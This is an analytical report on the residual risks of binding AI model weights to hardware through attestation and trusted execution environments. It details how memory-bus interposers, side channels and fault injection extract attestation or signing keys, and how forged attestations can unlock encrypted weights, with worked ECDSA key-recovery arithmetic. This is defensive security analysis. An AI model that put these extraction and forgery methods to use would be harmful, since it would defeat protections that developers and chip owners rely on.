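# Residual risks of hardware-anchored model governance

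## How a model is bound to hardware, and where the binding can fail

Hardware-anchored model governance uses secret keys inside computer chips to control who can run an AI model and under what conditions. A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's consent. Encrypting the file helps only in part, because the machine that runs the model has to decrypt it, and on an ordinary machine the administrator can then read the weights out of memory. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are not yet usable at the scale of a modern model, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. A readable copy must therefore exist somewhere, and binding the model to hardware confines that copy to a chip that has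 first proved its identity and what software it is running. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place.

Suppose a developer ships encrypted weights to a deployer, the organisation that runs the model, here on 1,000 servers it owns or operates. The developer keeps the decryption key in a key service on its own premises, which releases the key only to servers that pass a check of their hardware and software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes nearly this case among its examples and lists the customer as a possible attacker. Chip makers now sell products for this arrangement. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA, a chip designer, introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers belonging to cloud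 companies and other firms, according to a Chinese news item, 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

### One unlock from start to finish

Everything in the sequence depends on digital signatures. A signature uses a pair of matching numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a short string from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that only the owner still has the key.

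The unlock starts in the chip factory, where the maker gives each chip an attestation key, the private key with which the device signs statements about itself. NVIDIA fuses such a key into its GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic, and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to get a key into a chip. The factory can generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, but must then protect the generator and the whole path to the chip, using other keys that somebody had to install securely beforehand. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself, so that the private half never leaves it. The factory must still make sure that the public key it vouches for came from the chip, or an attacker could substitute their own.

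The developer's key service has had no prior contact with the deployer's chips, so it uses a certificate chain to verify that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The chip maker signs a certificate for an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to sign certificates for individual chips. The key service stores only the maker's topmost public key and checks each signature in the chain back to that key.

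A chain of this kind authenticates every chip in a product line, including one that an attacker bought second-hand. Birkholz and colleagues describe the similar case of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same brand. The developer can narrow the check by listing the public keys of the deployer's 1,000 servers. It probably should, since otherwise a key extracted from any chip of that type might unlock the weights. Even with a list, the developer must assume that the chip's built-in start-up code and signing circuits work correctly, because nothing in the chain tests them. They are a root of trust, meaning that all the other checks depend on them.

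The central processor in the deployer's server contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates and encrypts a program so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine with a temporary key that no other virtual machine shares. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPUs have their own protection, but it works only with a confidential virtual machine on the central processor. Intel recommends checking both together because trust in the GPU relies on the central processor's TEE.

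While the virtual machine loads, the server measures the software by computing its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing one byte of the file produces an unrelated value. Each layer of software measures the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the core of the operating system, and so on. No layer should be able to alter the measurement that the previous layer recorded of it.

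The server measures a software image that the developer built and that holds no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want this image to be a generic loader that can decrypt and run many different models, because anyone with a copy could take it apart and find whatever it contained. The measurement is a hash that identifies the image but doesn't show whether it is well made, so a loader with a serious bug still has a valid hash. The hash also doesn't show that the program matches the source code an auditor read, unless several parties can compile that source independently and get the same file.

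The verifier is the party or program that checks an attestation or licence and decides whether to accept it. In the example, it is part of the developer's key service. It sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable random number used only once, which the server must include in what it signs. If the reply contains the right nonce, the server must have signed it after the verifier chose the number, so the verifier can reject an old recorded reply. This guarantee that a message is current is called freshness. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may be older, for example if the device stored them when it booted.

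A small program in the virtual machine collects reports from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements, and ties them to the nonce. The hardware signs the result to produce an attestation, a statement about the hardware's identity and measurements. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the attestation also includes a temporary public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE.

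The verifier checks the signatures and certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects, called reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* requires it to reject stale evidence, unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features and an unapproved GPU state. It must also reject any key or device that the maker or the developer has revoked, meaning declared no longer trusted. Whoever supplies the reference values largely determines what the verifier accepts. In the *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of servers, the supplier of the confidential-computing software registers these values together with the platform operator. In the example the platform operator is the deployer, and a developer that distrusts it would want to set the values alone.

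If everything matches, the key service releases the decryption key, encrypted with the temporary public key from the attestation. The message travels over the deployer's network, but only the virtual machine with the matching private key can decrypt it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss where the key service should run, a choice that affects how easily an attacker could decrypt the weights. Using the key-management product of the cloud company that also hosts the model is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit one access rule and decrypt them without attacking any chip. Running the service on the developer's own machine, as in the example, avoids that route, but the developer then has to build the service securely, validate attestations correctly and expose it to an outside network. The key service can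 also run inside the TEE itself, so that the key never leaves protected memory, though this is awkward on some current systems because they offer no safe permanent storage. NVIDIA's own sequence puts the keys in an "on-prem" service. If that means the customer's premises, as it seems to, the arrangement may carry a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about, which is that whoever hosts a key service protected only by software rules is technically able to decrypt the weights.

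The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in protected memory, encrypts them again for the transfer to the GPU, and begins to accept requests. In NVIDIA's benchmark of a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, protection reduced throughput by only 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. NVIDIA's post reporting the benchmark describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Unless the developer adds later checks, a server that passed may therefore still hold readable weights days later, regardless of what the developer has since learned about it.

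### What the binding achieves, and its uses

A thief can use a stolen credential (a key, licence or signed permission without which the model or chip should not work) as well as its owner can, unless it is bound to hardware. With the binding in place, a thief who copies the disks of all 1,000 servers gets only ciphertext, and a stolen password does not help on an unauthorised machine, because that machine cannot produce an acceptable attestation. Ordinary administrators can no longer read the weights either. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* includes protection against a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory and against the use of standard debugging tools on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can still store the ciphertext and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to be broken.

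The most developed use is confidential inference, which means running a trained model while keeping the weights, the user's data or both secret. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a version designed to protect the user's data. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers submit (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can check that the software does not log or leak data.

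A compute licence would control the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that perform operations only if they hold a valid licence, which a government or developer could issue. Most of these mechanisms are still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes on-chip metering of computation, including the proposals for embedded off-switches and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, as still requiring research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to build such mechanisms and a further four years to deploy them widely enough.

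Location checks are meant to help enforce export controls. The United States restricts where advanced AI chips may go, and smugglers divert some of them through third countries. If chips could reliably report their location, an honest owner could show that it still has them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments could combine these reports with a mechanism that disables chips in prohibited places.

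A developer may also want to lock a model to particular devices, a case Birkholz and colleagues describe for products already in customers' hands. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and no real chips. The demonstration therefore shows the format of the check but does not test the strength of the hardware.

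### What the vendors leave out

The companies that sell this hardware are fairly open about its limits. NVIDIA's threat model for proprietary weights excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through physical or timing effects rather than through the intended output. It also excludes a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, faulty inference code inside the virtual machine, a malicious image from the model's provider, and an application that logs users' requests. The platform operator can always switch the server off or block its network, so these protections don't guarantee that the model stays available. NVIDIA also trusts the operator for "correct launch mechanics", which is a strong assumption when the deployer is under suspicion.

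The processor makers take the same position on physical attacks. In 2025 academic researchers carried out an attack they named TEE.fail, using an interposer, a small circuit placed between a processor and its memory, to read encrypted memory traffic on current servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. However, Singh's presentation of SEV-SNP included protection against "offline" physical attacks such as cold boot, in which someone recovers data from memory chips after cutting the power.

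Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and adds that owners can show which machines they control with the certificates they hold. This advice helps when the owner is a reputable cloud company and the feared attacker is an outsider, but proof that a server is in the deployer's building does not reassure a developer who fears the deployer itself.

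AMD and Intel differ in emphasis on side channels. After researchers showed how a malicious host could trace the memory accesses of a confidential virtual machine, AMD's *TDXRay* classed the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks if it follows Intel's guidance. In both cases, whoever writes the image, which in the example is the developer, has to prevent the leaks.

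These exclusions matter most for the models that most need protection. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves. According to a summary of RAND's report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, those two levels call for a TEE that includes protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say that TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect against physical attacks on a running machine, so that protection would have to come from other measures, such as locks, guards and sealed enclosures. If the deployer is fully compromised, its software, firmware, staff, premises and records are all under the attacker's control, so its guards would not keep the attacker out.

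The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", rather than impossible. Any measure of the remaining risk therefore has to start by comparing what an attack would cost with what the attacker would gain.

### Where the chain can fail

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks, which come with the components a developer buys, from introduced risks, which come from the developer's own design and settings. A developer can patch quickly against systemic risks and search for unknown flaws, but it cannot redesign the chip. Both kinds occur along the path of a single unlock, which can fail in six places:

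1. The key. Whoever extracts an attestation key can sign any statement on any machine, and the signature will be valid. The theft of a chip maker's own signing key would be worse, since the thief could then certify devices that do not exist.

2. The statement it signs. The key can stay safely in the chip and still sign something false, if an attacker misleads the firmware or circuits that gather the measurements.

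3. The verifier. It may check a signature incorrectly or release keys to a virtual machine in debug mode, whose memory the operator can inspect. It may also go on accepting an old image after the developer has found a flaw in it, in which case the deployer only has to start the old image again.

4. The local check. Some checks run on the deployer's own hardware with no outside party involved, such as a chip that examines its own licence. The deployer can try to skip the check, alter its result or feed it an old copy of the data it relies on.

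5. The people and premises. An administrator of the key service can change the release rules, and an intruder on the developer's build machine can plant code in the image before anyone measures it. At the other end, a technician in the deployer's server room can attach instruments to a running server.

6. The authorised use itself. The deployer can pass every check honestly and then put the model to a purpose the developer would have refused, or question it systematically in order to reconstruct what it contains. Attestation covers the software that is running. It has no bearing on what the deployer asks the model or does with the answers.

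## Extracting attestation keys from encrypted memory

The developer's key service accepts an attestation because only a genuine chip should hold the private key that signed it. But Intel servers with SGX or TDX also keep their attestation keys outside the chip, in main memory on ordinary plug-in modules, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*. SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects a single program, or enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. TDX still relies on an SGX enclave to sign its attestations. The processor encrypts this memory, so someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext. In the autumn of 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed twice that the ciphertext is enough to work out the key.

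### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory in small blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext C of a block depends on the secret key K, the block's address a and the data P:

C = E(K, a, P)

The formula includes the address so that the same data encrypts differently at different addresses, but nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes 0 to an address, then 1, then 0 again, the first and third ciphertexts are identical. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

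An observer can learn a lot from such repetition without decrypting anything. Suppose a block holds the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the observer sees two ciphertexts alternate there. If they know the answer once, perhaps because the program always starts with "no", they know what both ciphertexts mean at that address until the machine restarts with a new key. The method works only for blocks that take few values, or values the observer can predict. Model weights are probably a poor target because 16 bytes of weights can take far too many values to list, so an observer does better to look for a key.

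In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) acknowledges the weakness. Each 64-byte line of memory contains four blocks, and each block has its own dictionary. Intel rates the protection of secrets against physical attack as "partial", and there is no protection against a physical attacker who puts old data back. The encryption works against someone who sees the ciphertext once, for instance after a shutdown, but not against someone who watches the data change.

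Intel gave up a stronger design when it moved SGX to servers. The first version, for personal computers, mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so equal data did not give equal ciphertext. It also kept a tree of counters that let the processor detect old data. According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper first released in 2021, the counters took up memory, and the processor had to fetch several levels of them, which slowed down programs that used a lot of protected memory. Customers meanwhile wanted to put whole applications into enclaves. Without the tree, encryption added only a small delay to each memory access. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a step back that Intel took to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel's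 paper already acknowledges, in its comparison of the two designs, that the new one protects secrets only from an adversary who sees the ciphertext once.

A repair would need new hardware, because Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption engine through microcode, the low-level processor code that a maker can update after sale. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel has discontinued the version of SGX that resisted these attacks. Programmers can mix random data into each block, but Intel warns that doing this once only enlarges the dictionary. The random data has to change on every write, which takes extra storage.

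Intel and AMD have both blocked an easier attack, in which malicious software on the host reads the ciphertext. Intel's processors return a fixed pattern instead, and AMD's Zen 5 processors have a comparable feature called ciphertext hiding. Neither feature stops an interposer, which picks up the signals from the wires.

### How one leaked number gives away the private key

Intel and AMD both use a common signature method, ECDSA, for attestation. For every signature, the signer picks a fresh random number k. Cryptographers call k a nonce too, but it is different from the nonce that the verifier sends to ensure freshness, because k must stay secret forever. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k, by a step that nobody knows how to reverse in practice, and then calculates

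s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key, z is a hash of the message, and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k mod n.

Anyone who receives the signature knows r, s, z and n. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, so the private key is safe as long as k is. An attacker who learns k can multiply both sides by k, subtract z and multiply by the inverse of r:

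d = (s·k − z)·r⁻¹ mod n

As a small example, let n = 23, d = 7, k = 5 and z = 4, and take r = 9 as given. The inverse of 5 modulo 23 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. The signer computes 14 × (4 + 9 × 7) = 938, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so s = 18.

The attacker now has s = 18 and has learned that k = 5. They compute 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. They then multiply 17 by the inverse of 9, which is 18 because 9 × 18 = 162 is 1 more than 7 × 23. The product is 306, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23, so the private key is 7.

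With n = 23 an attacker could try every k. In real signatures n usually has more than 70 digits, but the attacker can get k from memory traffic instead. To produce a single signature, the signing code works through all of k a few bits at a time, and for each piece it picks one entry from a short precomputed table. Careful programmers make the code's running time and the order of its memory accesses independent of k, but the encrypted values still repeat. Chuang and colleagues build a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, recognise which entry the program picks, and so learn that piece of k.

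### WireTap and TEE.fail

The researchers disclosed WireTap, the earlier of the two attacks, on 30 September 2025. It targeted SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and its interposer only observed the traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The team then tried the stolen key on four blockchain networks that use SGX to keep secrets from the people who run their computers. On a test version of Secret Network, a forged attestation was enough to obtain the network's secret seed. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also fake proofs that a computer was storing files on Crust.

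TEE.fail followed four weeks later and extended the method to DDR5. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the researchers as saying that this exposes the newest products to the attack, including the confidential virtual machines on which NVIDIA's GPU protection depends. Intel says the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6.

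Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts and outdated instruments not designed for DDR5. The low cost is a large part of the result, because companies that rely on TEEs had often argued that bus attacks need expensive equipment in a controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind, which they attribute to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That earlier attack followed the unencrypted addresses on the memory bus to see which data a program was using, so the two set-ups did not do quite the same job.

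An attacker needs administrator rights on the host as well as access to the wires. The interposer could watch only one memory channel, and this type of server needs at least sixteen before SGX or TDX will start. The researchers therefore changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel at a moment they controlled. The deployer in the example already has administrator rights and access to the server room, but an intruder who slips into the room would need those rights as well as an interposer.

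On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a single signing operation. This key belongs to one machine and is certified by Intel, and the machine uses it to certify the attestation keys that sign individual statements. The machine had the status "UpToDate", the highest in Intel's system, so a verifier that required the latest security updates would still have accepted it. They then used the extracted key to certify attestation keys they had made themselves. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest trust level, and that the attack took about 15 minutes.

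On AMD, the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding available. These keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system, so this part of the work did not let the team impersonate an AMD chip.

The loader in the example also has a temporary private key in memory, which it uses to receive the weights' decryption key. In a separate attack on Secret Network's Intel enclaves, Chuang and colleagues extracted a similar key, which a node used to agree on shared secrets with others, and used it to get the network's master key. A deployer could probably extract the loader's temporary key in the same way, then decrypt the key service's message to get the weights' decryption key. The deployer would not need to forge an attestation to do this.

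### What one stolen key allows

Suppose the deployer extracts the Provisioning Certification Key from one of its 1,000 servers. It can now use an ordinary computer, with no TEE at all, and sign a statement that describes a protected virtual machine running the developer's loader. The measurements match the reference values, because the deployer has seen them in honest attestations. The verifier's nonce doesn't help either, since the forger receives the nonce first and signs afterwards. The statement contains a temporary public key that the deployer made itself, so when the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key for it, the deployer can read the reply. (The service would also ask for evidence from a GPU, which the researchers borrowed from a different computer.)

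What an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key depends on what the verifier requires. As Sakurai notes, the maker's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the chip it came from. If the verifier accepts only chips on the developer's list of approved servers, it will therefore reject keys that outsiders extract from their own chips, but not keys that the deployer extracts from the approved servers.

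Verifiers that accept any genuine chip are much more exposed, and many verifiers did so in 2025. The WireTap researchers said that the stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The TEE.fail researchers got a forged attestation accepted on the test network of Automata, a project that checks Intel attestations for other blockchain projects on 11 networks. Any project that relies only on that check to admit computers has the same problem, and an attacker needs only one processor to exploit it everywhere.

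A class break is an attack that, once carried out on one device, defeats the protection of many. Bus interposition must be repeated on each machine to extract its key, so it is not quite a class break against the hardware. This distinction hardly matters for the weights, because all 1,000 servers unlock the same file and the deployer needs only one readable copy.

### Device keys, shared secrets and root keys

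The damage from a leak depends on how many machines rely on the secret. A leaked device key does the least damage, and AMD has tried to limit it further by tying the key to the firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that each chip contains a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly to make a chain of values. Put simply, firmware version 10 receives one value in the chain, and version 9 receives the hash of that value. The newer firmware can calculate the older value, but nobody can run a hash backwards, so someone who steals the version 9 key cannot sign as version 10. After an update, a verifier that requires the new version rejects the stolen key.

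The scheme fails if the root seed leaks. Shen and Qin extracted it by software alone from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. With the seed they could derive the key for any firmware version, including unreleased ones, so the stolen seed remains useful after a patch. AMD responds in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that the first stage of the attack has not worked since firmware it released in 2021. This is less reassuring to a developer because the deployer can choose the firmware. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall an old version, extract the seed and then sign with the newest version number. The attack permanently compromises the affected chip but no others.

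Secrets are riskier when many machines share them. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, from sgx.fail, reports that every computer's enclave in Secret Network contains the same private key, so an attacker who breaks into any one of them can read the whole network's confidential data. The designers could hardly avoid sharing something, since all the computers have to process the same encrypted records. The developer in the example faces a similar constraint, because every server has to end up with the same weights.

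A chip maker can also share a secret across a product line. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Intel's Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost processors. Intel (2026) said in a security announcement that this key decrypts the device-specific SGX keys. If the researcher's claim is right, the same key may decrypt the SGX keys of other chips in the family, though an attacker would presumably still need each chip's encrypted copy. Intel said that only Gemini Lake and its refreshed version are affected, that TDX is not, and that the researcher had used old vulnerabilities on badly configured machines.

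Theft of the chip maker's own root key would have the widest effect, because the thief could use it to certify devices that do not exist. Replacing the key would require issuing new certificates for every genuine chip.

Johnson and colleagues state that Intel also keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning root key, from which it derives the device's certification key. Servers with several processors generate this root key themselves but must then send a copy to Intel's registration service. A break-in at Intel could therefore expose many device keys without physical access to a server, though no public evidence suggests that this has happened. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also raises the possibility, which it labels speculative, that a government could order a chip maker to hand over such keys.

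### Revocation and its limits

Once someone knows that a key has leaked, the chip maker can revoke it by adding its certificate to a published list, and verifiers that consult the list will reject further signatures from that key. Sakurai observes that this starts with a report to the maker, who may take some time to act. An organisation that issues certificates for its own machines can withdraw one faster, and in Sakurai's prototype the extra check took less than a millisecond. The developer in the example can act faster still because it runs the key service and can delete a server from the approved list as soon as it suspects a problem.

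The theft of an attestation key gives little cause for suspicion. Copying the key does not damage the original, so the server continues to work and to pass honest checks, and the forged signatures are mathematically valid. An outside thief might be detected if the key service received two requests for the decryption key from the same server within an hour, or a request from an unfamiliar network. A deployer can avoid these signs by substituting the forged request for a real one the next time the server restarts. Nobody else is likely to report the theft, because the people who could see the interposer work for the deployer.

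Replacing keys on a schedule helps somewhat. On Intel machines, the owner can do a factory reset of SGX, which gives the server a new identity. Forgeries under the old identity then fail if verifiers accept only the new one. But the reset doesn't change the memory encryption, so an attacker who still has access to the machine can extract the new key in the same way, in perhaps 15 minutes. The developer would also be relying on the deployer to carry out the reset.

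Revocation stops further key releases, but even prompt revocation cannot recall weights that the deployer has already decrypted. The deployer can use and copy the decrypted file without a key or attestation. Revocation can still protect the developer's next model, provided that the developer hasn't yet released that model's key to the same machines.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

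Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap because, as it had explained in a 2021 paper, its memory encryption offers only "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical access. Intel recommends a stricter mode that checks memory integrity, but for a different kind of interposer attack, which redirects memory addresses. That mode uses the same deterministic encryption, so it does not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. AMD likewise refers to the threat model in its technical paper on SEV-SNP.

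The makers are right about what their documentation says. Chuang and colleagues accept that server TEEs were built for data centres whose operators take care of physical security, but reply that many customers adopt TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admitted any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it was, so the person with physical access was the one the TEE was supposed to keep out. The general description of the technology encourages customers to expect this protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs separate who runs the chip from who secures it and from who controls the data. The separation between running the chip and securing it fails when the operator has an interposer.

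Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, takes a third view. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes her as saying that removing the host from the set of trusted parties is a bad idea, because no security layer has ever been perfect. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and she thinks such a company would not risk its business by stealing from its customers. Her argument is sensible for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but much weaker for a deployer that wants one particular set of weights and may value them at far more than $1,000 and an afternoon's work.

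The networks that responded publicly to the attacks seem to have accepted the makers' position in practice. All of them already restricted who could join or began to do so afterwards, for instance by admitting only approved processors or machines in known data centres. The WireTap researchers had recommended such restrictions. They amount to choosing a trusted operator, which a developer cannot do when its weights have to run in the deployer's own building.

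## Side channels and induced faults in the chip that holds the key

The attacks on server memory worked because Intel's signing software kept its keys in memory modules outside the processor. Other designs keep the key inside a chip and never send it over an exposed wire. The chip may be a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and records measurements, or a secure element, a small microcontroller like the one in a bank card. It may also be a security processor, a separate core inside a larger processor, such as the one that signs attestations on AMD servers. An attacker can still measure such a chip while it uses the key, or disturb it until it makes an error they can exploit. Both attacks usually require physical access, which the deployer in the example has.

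### How a chip leaks the key it is using

Timing is the simplest side channel. Suppose a chip checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. A guess with the right first digit takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the difference can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Signing code can leak in the same way. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers found signing times that depended on secrets in an Intel TPM and one from STMicroelectronics. Both companies fixed the problem with firmware updates.

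Power use also depends on the data. Very roughly, a circuit draws more power when the binary value it is writing contains more 1s. The changing currents also produce an electromagnetic field, and a small coil held above the chip can pick up the field from one part of it. A single measurement is usually too noisy to read a key from, so the attacker compares many measurements with a guess.

AES, the most common cipher, combines each input byte with a key byte and replaces the result with an entry from a public table. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess one key byte, work out how many 1s each table entry would contain, and check whether the measured power follows the prediction. In this small example the table entries are the real ones, but the power readings are invented:

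| Input byte | Measured power | Predicted 1s if the key byte is 9 | Predicted 1s if the key byte is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 38 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation between power and prediction is 0.99 for the guess 9 and 0.17 for the guess 5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With only five readings, some of the other 254 guesses would also fit well by luck, so a real attacker takes many more readings. The method is powerful because it treats each byte separately. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, so the attacker tests 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸ whole keys.

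Signature keys are vulnerable too. According to *Zirah* (2026), Chen and colleagues used correlation analysis to attack ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. They recovered one of the numbers that make up the secret key, with 99.99 percent confidence, from 157 measurements of the standard's unprotected reference code running on a small microcontroller.

### EUCLEAK: a secure element with a mask that was too short

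Secure elements have the strongest reputation of these components because laboratories test them against attackers with physical access to the chip. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) nevertheless extracted ECDSA private keys from secure elements made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations.

The leak was in the step that computes k⁻¹, the inverse of the secret random number used in each ECDSA signature. Infineon's software used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds an inverse through a series of divisions. To invert 5 modulo 23, it divides 23 by 5 and gets 4, remainder 3. It then divides 5 by 3 and gets 1, remainder 2. Finally, it divides 3 by 2 and gets 1, remainder 1. Someone who knows the quotients 4, 1 and 1 and the starting number 23 can work back to the 5. In Infineon's chips, the time each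 division took depended on the numbers, and Roche could measure these times from the electromagnetic signal well enough to reconstruct the number being inverted.

As a defence, Infineon's chip first multiplied k by a random number, called a mask, so the attack revealed only the product. However, the mask was just 32 bits long, and a computer can search all of the about four billion possible values. Once the attacker has k, they can calculate the private key with the same formula as in the memory attacks.

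The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the final measurements Roche used an oscilloscope that would add about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker has to open the device and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signs. Roche estimates that the whole visit would take less than an hour, although he did not work out how to reseal the case. His analysis then took about 24 hours, most of it by hand. He got five successful attacks from 200 signatures on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites.

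Developing the method took two years, with long pauses. Roche first practised on a smart card that had a similar chip and let him load keys he chose. The card could also verify signatures, which uses the same inversion but no secrets, so he could study the inversion on numbers he already knew. An attacker who starts from the published method can skip most of this work.

Roche recovered full keys from the smart card and the YubiKey. On a newer Infineon security chip, the Optiga Trust M, he confirmed the same leak while the chip verified signatures, and on Infineon's Optiga TPM he saw a similar pattern of divisions. He concludes that both Optiga chips are vulnerable. This seems likely, but he did not extract a key from either.

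Infineon fixed the flaw by making the mask as long as k. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's cryptographic software with its own in May 2024. Most of the chips already in use will stay vulnerable, because their owners cannot update the software.

### Making a chip skip a check or reveal a secret

Fault injection changes what the chip does. A processor needs a minimum voltage to finish each step in time, and if the voltage drops very briefly, the processor may skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. A natural target is secure boot, in which a chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware before running it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on this check, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the voltage at the exact moment of the check. A chip without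 protection then accepts firmware that the maker never signed.

A fault can also expose a key directly. Some signers calculate k from the message and the private key, so they use the same k whenever they sign the same message. If a fault changes r in one of two such signatures, the attacker has two equations with the same two unknowns. Take the earlier example with n = 23 and z = 4, where the correct signature was r = 9 and s = 18, and suppose that a faulty one has r = 10 and s = 1. Modulo 23, this gives

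18k = 4 + 9d and k = 4 + 10d

The only solution is k = 5 and d = 7, which is the private key.

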